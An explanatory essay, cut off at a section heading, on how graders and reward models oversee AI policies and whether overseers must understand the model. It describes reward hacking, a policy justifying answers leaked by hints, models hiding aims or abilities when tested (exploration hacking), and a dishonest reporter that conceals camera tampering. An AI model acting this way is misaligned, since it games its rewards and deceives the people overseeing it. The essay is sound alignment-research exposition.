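# Pattern-matching graders and understanding graders in the oversight of capable AI models

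## How graders oversee models, and what it means for one to understand

Developers train and check AI models by scoring what the models produce. The scorer, called a grader, may be a person who picks the better of two answers, a program that runs code against tests, or another AI model that returns a number. The model being trained or overseen is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. People can read only a small part of what a widely used model writes, so automated graders do most of the oversight, and their mistakes leave gaps in it.

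Many graders score an answer by features that usually accompany correctness, such as fluency, length, a confident tone and a familiar layout. Researchers disagree over how much this matters. For some purposes, a grader that recognizes what good work looks like may be enough. For others, the grader may have to tell good work from a convincing imitation, or the overseer may need to know something about the model that produced the answer. How grading works and what "understanding" means are both relevant to this disagreement.

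### From a score to a change in behavior

In the usual training loop, the policy writes several answers to one question, the grader scores each of them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an algorithm that subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28, so the best answer gets an adjustment of roughly +1.4, the worst gets roughly −1.4, and the other two get 0. In the simplest version, the same adjustment applies to every word of an answer, including words that didn't make it any better or worse.

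The training algorithm has access only to an answer's score, not its correctness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and the proxy reward that the grader supplies. Because a grader reduces each answer to a single number, a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score. Early in training, the proxy and the true objective tend to rise together. Under strong optimization, the policy moves toward kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data, where the two can diverge. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy gains reward through its grader's errors without doing the task better. Developers often add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which limits how far the policy can move toward these unfamiliar kinds of output.

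Graders can also affect what users see without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers and the system shows the user only the one the grader scores highest. A larger N makes it more likely that the answers include a good one, but also that they include a bad one that happens to score well.

### The graders in use

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and repeatable. They can also verify a model's claims, for example by checking the database for a reservation after an agent says it has booked a flight. But they reject valid answers that their designers did not foresee. In one flight-booking test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result, and the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

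Human raters cost far more and work slowly. In exchange they often supply the gold labels, the best available record of whether an output is really correct, against which developers measure every other grader. To stretch a limited supply of human judgments, developers train a reward model, a model that learns from them to give any output a numerical score. The standard method shows raters pairs of answers, records which one they prefer, and fits the Bradley-Terry formula:

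$$P(A_1 \succ A_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\big(s(Q,A_1)-s(Q,A_2)\big) = \frac{e^{s(Q,A_1)}}{e^{s(Q,A_1)}+e^{s(Q,A_2)}}$$

Here Q is the question, A₁ and A₂ are the two answers, s is the score the reward model gives, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the second's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score new answers without a person present.

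The formula contains no term for why a rater preferred an answer. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, point out that ordinary training therefore doesn't explicitly teach a reward model to separate the qualities that caused a preference from features that merely accompanied them. If raters mostly chose the longer answer because longer answers contained more facts, a score that rises with length fits the data well.

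Other reward models learn from correctness labels instead of preferences. An outcome reward model learns to predict whether a whole solution is right, usually from an automatic check of the final answer. A process reward model scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained one on 800,000 human labels, which marked individual steps in 75,000 mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that each step is correct, so one bad step can lower it sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the product falls to about 0.08. They tested the model with best-of-N selection on 500 mathematics problems outside the training data, with a pool of 1,860 sampled solutions per problem. It picked a solution with the correct final answer for 78.2% of the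 problems. It did better than both the outcome reward model and choosing the most common answer at every value of N, and its lead grew with N.

A judge is a general language model prompted to grade. When no mechanical check exists, developers often give the judge a rubric, which is a checklist written for the particular question. Rubrics make the criteria visible, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that they are still proxies, and that a rubric can become easier to exploit as the model being trained adapts to it. Judges can also explain their verdicts, but this helps only if the explanation is related to the verdict. To address this, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes training the judge on its reasons as well as its verdicts, so that the reasons have to support the verdicts.

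### Shortcuts

Like any system that learns from examples, a grader trained this way can come to rely on shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but isn't what makes the label right. A system that relies on one does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. The usual name for this problem, shortcut learning, comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

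Their image example comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of the NIH scans. On new scans from these two sources, the network had a 0.931 chance of ranking a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia above a randomly chosen scan without it, where guessing would score 0.5. On scans from hospitals in Indiana, the score fell to 0.815. A network could also identify which hospital system a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking scans only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data.

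These figures show that the shortcut was available, but not that the network took it. A further experiment gives stronger evidence that it did. When Zech and colleagues rebuilt the training data so that both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on data from those two sources. When they made one rate ten times the other, the network scored higher on data from those sources, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

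The language example concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested it on items that each give a claim, a reason, and two candidate assumptions, only one of which lets the reason support the claim. For the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly, with the reason that people can choose not to use it, the right assumption is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. In its best run, BERT got 77% of the items right, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao then trained it on the two assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, so there was no argument to comprehend. It still reached 71%. The word "not" was part of the explanation. In 64% of items, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and picking that one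 was right 61% of the time.

Finally, they negated the claims. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the other assumption becomes the right one, although nearly every word is the same. On a test set that combined the original and negated items, BERT's best score was 53%, about the same as guessing.

An ordinary test would have missed both failures. Developers normally hold back a random part of their data for testing, and a shortcut that works in the training part will work there too. Geirhos and colleagues explain that many rules fit the training data and fewer also fit fresh data of the same kind, but those that fit both still include shortcuts as well as the intended rule. Only a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases people use it on, separates the intended rule from the shortcuts. An answer grader is in the same position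 as the X-ray network, because it sorts answers into good and bad as the network sorted scans. There is good evidence that real reward models also rely on shortcuts.

### A test for understanding

An overseer needs to know how a grader's score changes when the answer changes. Whether the grader "really" understands the answer, in the sense of having some inner grasp of it, is hard to settle, and oversight does not depend on it. The overseer can run two tests. The first is to make a correct answer wrong while keeping its surface the same, for instance by flipping a sign in the fourth line of a derivation without changing the layout, length or tone. This should lower the score. The second is to change the surface without affecting correctness, for instance by removing headings and confident phrases, which should leave the score unchanged.

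An understanding grader's score changes when the correctness of an answer changes, but not when only the presentation does. A pattern-matching grader scores an answer by features that usually accompany correctness, whether or not the answer is correct. The two can agree on almost all ordinary answers, because in those answers the features and correctness occur together.

Both halves of the test are necessary. A grader that gave every answer the same score would be unaffected by presentation, but it would be useless because it couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. A grader that lowered its score for every edit would catch the flipped sign, but would also mark down a correct answer for losing its headings.

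Srivastava and colleagues state the same idea formally. They divide an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, and assume that true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. A good reward model is then sensitive to the causal attributes and invariant to the spurious ones. Their training method, Crome, builds pairs of answers for each requirement. For sensitivity, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one causal attribute, and the label records which version is better. For invariance, Crome attaches two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses that question, so their remaining differences should not count, and the label is a tie.

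In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) turn the invariance half into a measurement. They start from a pair in which one answer is preferable, edit the surface of that answer by simple rules, and record how far the reward model's margin between the two answers moves and whether the preference flips. They point out that a preferred answer being longer and tidier than its rival does not by itself indicate a problem, provided the preference survives when the length and tidiness are removed. So whether a feature acts as a shortcut depends on the grader as well as the data. They also concede that an edit meant to change only the surface may sometimes remove useful information, in which case the score should fall.

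A small calculation shows why agreement on ordinary answers can mislead. In a set of 1,000 answers, 600 are correct and 400 are wrong. A cue, such as a neat closing line that restates the result, appears in 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. A pattern-matching grader that accepts all the answers with the cue and rejects the rest will accept 540 correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and reject 60 correct and 360 wrong. It makes 900 right decisions, an accuracy of 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 40 out of 400, or 10%.

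Another grader works through the content of each answer. It also errs on a tenth of the correct answers and a tenth of the wrong ones, so its figures on these 1,000 answers are identical, but its errors are unrelated to the cue. The policy could then learn to add the closing line every time without changing how often it is right.

| | Cue in 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers (either grader) | Cue in every answer: grader that accepts the cue | Cue in every answer: grader that checks the content |
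|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 600) | 540 | 600 | 540 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 400) | 40 | 400 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 58% | 100% | 58% |

The pattern-matching grader now accepts everything, so its accuracy equals the share of answers that are correct, and its approval gives no information about whether a particular answer is correct. Training pushes the policy toward this point from the start, because it rewards the 40 wrong answers with the cue but not the 60 correct answers without it.

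In the case shown in the bottom row, a developer who tracked progress with the same grader used in training would see approval climb from 58% to 100% while the answers got no better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that the test is circular if one family of judges supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. It recommends using an unrelated judge, human judgments kept out of training, or a measure that a program can verify.

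On this definition, understanding comes in degrees, and the grader that checks content still gets a tenth of its decisions wrong. Understanding is also relative to a range of cases, so calling a grader an understanding grader is not very informative unless the range is named. A judge may respond properly to errors in school algebra but miss them in research mathematics, or catch a false date but overlook a subtly invalid inference.

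Two graders of the same familiar type can also differ on whether they meet the definition. A program that compares text character by character will reject a wrong number, but it will also reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", so it fails the half of the test about presentation. A program that compares numerical values passes both halves for questions with a numerical answer, though few people would say it comprehends anything.

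One fair objection is that passing such a test proves only that the grader withstood the edits somebody thought to try. Geirhos and colleagues note that some shortcuts in image recognition are patterns people can barely see, and that the Winograd Schema Challenge, a common-sense test for language models, contained more shortcuts than its designers had envisioned. They advise against crediting a system with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its results just as well. The test also requires somebody to know which edits change the correctness, which becomes difficult when there is a large capability gap, meaning that the policy is much more skilled at the task than the grader.

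### The task, the reasoning and the model

People who say that an overseer must understand often have different things in mind. The overseer might understand the task, and so be able to recognize a correct answer. It might understand the reasoning in the output, and so know whether the steps support the conclusion. Or it might understand the model, and so know why the model gave this answer and what it would do in other situations.

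A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a grader that checks only the final answer will accept it. Lightman and colleagues measured the effect of this by training small outcome reward models on identical solutions, labeled either by a final-answer check or by their large process reward model. Labels from the process reward model produced noticeably better outcome reward models, which they attributed to its better handling of right answers with bad reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* concludes that telling right final answers from wrong ones and finding the faulty step are different abilities, so a grader that does well on one still has to be tested on the other.

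*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes a case in which a grader also needs information about the model. The questions carried a hint that leaked the answer, and the policy answered some of them correctly only when the hint was there. In those cases, it had worked backward from the leaked answer to a justification. Two reward models from the top of a public ranking failed to pick out these answers, and often scored them higher than honest reasoning because the justifications were smooth. Judged on the task alone, the answers deserved acceptance. A careful reader might or might not have found a gap in the reasoning, since a justification built backward can still be valid line by line. Comparing the policy's answers with and without the hint revealed the problem, because the comparison gave information about the model that no single answer contains.

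The difference grows if a policy starts to take its grader into account. Wang and colleagues review evidence that training on shortcuts can lead a policy to represent the evaluator separately from the task. Two policies could then give the same correct answer with the same sound reasoning, but behave differently on the next question because one predicted that nobody would check it.

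## The view that pattern-matching graders are good enough

A grader can be wrong about many answers and still be useful. In training, it only has to score good answers above bad ones often enough to improve the model. A grader used to check answers is worth having if it does about as well as the people it replaces and costs less. A defender of pattern-matching graders can therefore admit that these graders rely on shortcuts and still deny that oversight needs anything better.

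### Crude rewards can draw out existing skills

The most surprising evidence comes from mathematics, where developers often train models with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with much worse ones. The main model they trained was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before the training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

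| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the model's own most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | Matching an answer labeled as incorrect | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

In the coin-flip experiment, rewards assigned without regard to the answer produced nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Even a poor pattern-matching grader uses more information about the answer than a coin flip does. If training only needs to elicit a skill the policy already has, the grader may not need to understand the answers.

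Shao and colleagues identified one such skill, which they call code reasoning. The model writes a short Python program within its solution and predicts the program's output without being able to run it. It did this in 65% of its answers before training, and those answers were right far more often than the ones in words alone. After training, the share was above 90%, even with the random reward. Making the model start every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% with no training at all. The same opening cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

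Shao and colleagues trace the way coin-flip rewards favor code to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can raise the probability of a word. The limit is proportional to the word's current probability. With a 20% limit, a word at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while a word at 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. Random pushes then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared and the results varied by chance. Most of the rewarded answers may have been right, but that would not explain the improvement, because the algorithm scores each answer against its group's average, and most of the answers it penalized would have been right too.

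An older experiment on ordinary preference training supports the same conclusion. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. This model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on general questions, 59% on technical questions and 64% on conversation. A model trained in the usual way, against a reward model fitted to preferences, beat the starting model in 58%, 58% and 63%.

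The judges in those comparisons were language models, which may also rate long answers higher, but that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions and 52% in conversation, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained model's. Singhal and colleagues concluded that the learned reward models had captured little beyond length. On general questions, only 2% of the increase in reward came from anything else.

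The mathematics result has drawn heavier criticism, partly because it depends on the model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models and found that the random, wrong-label and format rewards nearly always failed to help outside the Qwen family. Llama models and OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, true rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions postdate the model's training data. The other rewards changed the model's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

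Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included the MATH-500 test. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate was zero on a test released after the model. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved it, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes particular layers that shift the network from reasoning to recalling memorized answers under spurious rewards.

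Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the data of Shao and colleagues and found that about 16% of the answers labeled incorrect were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. For others, the checking program failed to recognize the same answer in a different notation. After they removed these answers, a model trained on wrong labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded only for format.

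This greatly weakens the evidence from the wrong-label result, but the random-reward result is harder to dismiss. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, as well as in Qwen-Math. Memorization is a poor explanation for the gains in Llama, which could complete so few of the test problems. The paper also argues that clipping makes a model more confident without giving it a useful learning signal, so clipping can't explain the gains by itself. Other groups did not see gains in Llama, and nobody has reconciled the findings.

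Even on the most favorable reading, the success of a reward that carries no information about correctness is evidence more about the policy than the grader. It shows that training can succeed with a bad grader, but a random reward would be useless for deciding whether to trust a particular answer. *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control, so that researchers can tell how much of an improvement comes from their real reward.

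### A student can outdo a flawed teacher

Coin flips are an extreme case. A more realistic worry is a grader that is usually right but less capable than the policy, as people may be when they supervise very capable models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023) studied this situation using a small model in place of human supervisors.

The procedure, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets it out, has three steps. Researchers train a small model on gold labels, and this becomes the teacher. The teacher labels further examples, mistakes included, and a large pretrained model, the student, learns from those labels. Finally, the researchers train the large model on gold labels instead, to find the ceiling of what it could have achieved. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

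$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of 0.

A student can do better than its teacher for much the same reason that crude rewards can work. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) repeats the hypothesis that a large pretrained model doesn't need to learn new abilities from the labels, which only indicate which task it should do. The true rule may be easier for the model to learn than the teacher's particular mistakes. Because the student could still learn those mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a training term that strengthens its confidence in its own predictions, which improved its accuracy on most of the language tasks they tried.

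*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives this some theoretical support. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher on tasks with numerical outputs by at least as much as the two disagree. For classification, it finds that the teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Training also has to stop before the student fits the teacher's labels too closely.

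Automated research recently produced a large gain. In an April 2026 study, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the best existing methods, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion, and recovered 23% of the gap. According to the technology site The Decoder, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then closed almost all of what remained in five more days. NeuronFeed, a news summary site, gives the final figure as 97%. It also reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding when the researchers applied it to data the agents hadn't worked on.

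NeuronFeed also reports that the methods brought no statistically significant improvement to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. The agents had worked to raise the PGR on particular models and data, so they may have found methods that suited those especially well. Anthropic's full report identifies the main bottleneck as finding measures that such agents can improve on without overfitting.

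The capability gap between teacher and student also matters. On an image-recognition benchmark, *Co-Supervised Learning* found a substantial PGR when the teacher was close to the student's ceiling, and a steady decline as the gap widened. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the method on models far beyond human ability. They also couldn't measure how well it was working, because calculating PGR requires gold labels to establish the student's ceiling, and the method is meant for tasks where nobody can supply those labels.

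Learning from a teacher's labels also differs from learning to score well with a grader. In these experiments the teacher labels a fixed set of examples, and its mistakes don't depend on what the student does, so the student can learn to ignore them. A policy in reinforcement learning has much less incentive to ignore a grading mistake that increases its reward every time it occurs, and experiments have measured policies learning to exploit such mistakes.

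### Known biases can be measured and removed

If the grader's mistakes follow simple features, developers might remove those features and keep the grader. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found biases in all five. Four were near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older model, DeBERTa.

The length test used school mathematics, where a correct answer can be long or short. Each question had a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer, at about 477 words instead of 171. DeBERTa barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, which their developers had trained not to favor long answers, instead gave correct answers lower scores for being long.

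Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer also reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. On questions that a model could otherwise get right, a user's wrong suggestion led it to favor the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

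To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues work on the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers into which it converts an answer before producing a score. For length, they average the activations for padded answers and for short ones, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that represents length inside the model. They then remove that component from the activations, h, of every answer:

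$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

Here pᵀh measures how far the activations point along the length direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α = 1 removes the whole component, so the final score can no longer depend on it. The correction needs few labeled examples and no retraining, and developers can remove several directions at once.

The corrections worked for length, hedging and, in most of the models, a preference for answers in certain positions in a list. In DeBERTa, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 on a general test. With all three corrections in place, average accuracy on that test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a best-of-64 selection on school mathematics, the length correction raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%.

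Two biases were hard to remove. The first was deference to users. Trying to remove it made the models agree less with wrong suggestions but also less with right ones, because the activations for agreement overlap with those for useful signals. The second was a mild preference for the writing style of particular language models. This preference can arise in different ways for different questions.

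The correction makes a score less sensitive to presentation, which is one part of the two-part test for understanding. It does little for the other part, sensitivity to correctness, as the gain of 0.7 points in the mathematics selection suggests. The correction doesn't enable a reward model to follow an argument it couldn't follow before.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty in *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026), which shares three authors with that study. They argue that removing one cue can redirect the policy to others. They trained a small Llama model against one of the leading reward models and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions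 with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left both where they had started, so the penalty was responsible. A likely reason is that the policy shortens its answers by dropping hedges, and the reward model scores the result well.

A multiple-choice test showed no change, so developers could easily miss the damage. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose developers have four starting models, and check one reward model with one correction on one fixed set of answers. The check gives the same result in all four cases, however detailed it is, and even if it includes the true quality of every answer. After training, though, one policy may have improved cleanly, another may have improved but picked up a new bias, a third may have swapped one bias for another, and a fourth may have got worse. The policies differ in the answers they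 write after training, which aren't in the fixed set. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported the evidence needed to show that a bias had gone rather than moved.

The experiment used one small policy and a blunt penalty, not Fein and colleagues' correction. When Lamparth and colleagues retested that correction on best-of-N selection, it still improved results for four of the five reward models and worsened them for one. The correction therefore remains useful, but the objection undermines the idea that developers can certify a grader by working through a list of known biases. They would have to examine how a policy behaves under the corrected grader, tracking at least the length of its responses, its confidence and its deference to users together.

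### Many patterns at once

A grader need not depend on a few cues that a policy could learn. It could hold a billion graded patterns and score a new answer by a weighted average of the grades of the patterns it resembles. Losing a few patterns would then hardly change the score. People who discuss how an AI system should evaluate its own plans have used this example to argue that the familiar failures are limited to simple graders that nobody updates. Fein and colleagues provide some support for this view, since they removed three directions from each reward model and lost less than one point of accuracy.

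Whether numbers bring safety depends on how the patterns fail. If each pattern's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of N patterns has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

If the patterns' errors are independent (ρ = 0), a billion patterns reduce the overall error to almost nothing. If the correlation is only 0.1, the overall error never falls below 0.32σ, however many patterns there are. Patterns that come from the same raters or the same kind of text are likely to share errors. All five reward models preferred the unhedged wrong answer, although they differed in size, origin and design. Training would also steer a policy toward any answers that many patterns misjudge in the same direction.

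The practical case is stronger for checking answers that nobody has optimized against the grader. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of prompting language models to grade open-ended work with a rubric. The tests covered student essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make models produce harmful content. The single-rubric method did best, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline automated graders, measured as the average distance from experts' scores on a common scale. In several cases it matched or beat people without expert training, using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

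Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results than the single rubric, which suggests that adding more items to check does not by itself improve grading.

The comparison with people was a small pilot, and the people were not experts. Dev and colleagues treat expert graders as the standard, note that earlier judges have agreed poorly with experts in specialized fields, and advise developers to validate a grader against experts before using it. Some reward models can select good answers without seeing the question, so a grader could score high on agreement while reading very little.

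### What the case depends on

For a pattern-matching grader to be good enough, the policy must already have the skill. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with very few examples, with wrong labels, and with rewards based on the models' own outputs. Given eight mathematics problems, a small Qwen mathematics model kept improving for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500. A Llama model reached its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. It had memorized the examples and often gave right answers after steps that didn't support them.

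The difference came from the models' prior training rather than their model family. On puzzles about graphs, which are rare in training data, Qwen also got worse once half of the labels were wrong. After Rahman and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematical text and worked-out reasoning, it learned under all three kinds of weak supervision, where it had failed before. A crude grader is therefore more likely to work for bringing out abilities a model already has than for teaching it new ones, and the overseer needs some independent evidence of which is happening.

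The grader's errors must also be hard for the policy to find, which depends partly on how long the policy searches. Suppose each wrong answer independently has a 1% chance of fooling the grader. The chance that at least one does is about 10% among 10 wrong answers, 63% among 100, and nearly 100% among 1,000. Limiting optimization therefore helps. When Singhal and colleagues removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the win rate of their length-only reward fell from 56% to 53% on general questions and from 64% to 51% in conversation. The penalty had kept the policy close to answers for which length was still a reasonable sign of quality.

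Longer training requires a grader that changes as the policy does. Developers can collect the policy's new outputs, label them and retrain the grader so that old tricks stop working. Each round may only move the policy on to another cue, as the length penalty did, but developers can keep correcting the grader if they keep checking for new cues. To label the outputs correctly, however, a person or another grader must recognize which of the answers the old grader rewarded were wrong, and a pattern-matching grader with the same blind spots can't do that.

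## The view that overseers must understand the model, not only its output

Retraining a grader to catch a policy's latest tricks works only while someone can recognize them. Even a grader that judged every answer correctly would not show why the model gave those answers or what it would do in an untested situation. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) compares a model with a hidden objective to a corporate spy who does the job well while secretly pursuing another agenda. A manager who reviewed only the spy's work would find nothing wrong. Some researchers therefore hold that overseers need evidence about the model itself, from its training, its internal computation or both.

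### Testing abilities and testing aims

In 2023, AI safety researchers argued for this view by distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do. Behavioral tests, which score only what the model writes or does, can measure its abilities. But the researchers argued that these tests can't establish the model's aims once it can recognize a test, as some current models can.

In the simplest behavioral test, testers give the model a task and record the result. A model that recognizes the test can give whatever answer suits it. More realistic tests help only up to a point, because a cautious model could behave well until it saw something that testers can't fake. The usual example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians published as a challenge. A model could check a proposed factorization instantly, but testers couldn't include a correct one in a test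 without first factoring the number.

Developers can counter a model that hides its abilities by training it on the task before they measure it, so that it loses reward for failing. Under reinforcement learning, the model could still avoid ever trying the successful action, which would leave nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Training on worked examples prevents it, because the model no longer chooses what it learns from. To keep hiding the ability, the model would have to control how training changes its own weights, which is probably very difficult.

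This remedy doesn't work for aims. A model that only pretends to share its developers' aims already gives the answers that training rewards, so training has nothing to correct. Catching such a model may also be harder than preventing one, since the tester has to outwit a capable model. On this view, developers should therefore have to show that they understand what kind of model they trained and why training produced it. The standard would become stricter as models became more capable, and behavioral tests would continue alongside it.

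Nobody has yet worked out what would show that an overseer understands a model. One candidate is causal scrubbing, in which researchers state which parts of a network matter for a behavior, scramble the rest, and check whether the behavior survives. But the claim that every part matters would always pass, because there would be nothing to scramble. Another candidate is to remove the training data believed to have caused a fault and retrain the model. If this repaired the fault, it would be good evidence that the developer had found the cause, but retraining the largest models would cost too much.

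### Two reporters that give the same answers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem more precisely. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to forecast what the camera would show next under a possible plan. The system carries out the plan whose forecast looks best to people. A plan that tampers with the camera could look as good as one that protects the diamond.

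The predictor must represent the tampering in some way to forecast the footage that follows it. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only for situations they understand. Developers would have to train the reporter on those situations and hope that it still answered truthfully in harder ones.

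Two different reporters would fit this training data. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan.

| What happens | Can people tell? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
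|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after crudely covering the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after replacing the camera's picture | No | No | Yes |

All the reliable training examples resemble the first three rows, where the reporters give the same answers, so training does not favor the honest one. If people mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

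This limits the two-part test for an understanding grader. A grader that had learned to predict what people believe would pass every version of the test that people could label, and would fail only on errors that people can't detect.

Proposals to favor the honest reporter have run into counterexamples. One proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a dishonest reporter could get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary with the state without being any more honest.

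These thought experiments don't establish that real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately set a strict standard, under which one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method.

### Reading the model's stated reasoning

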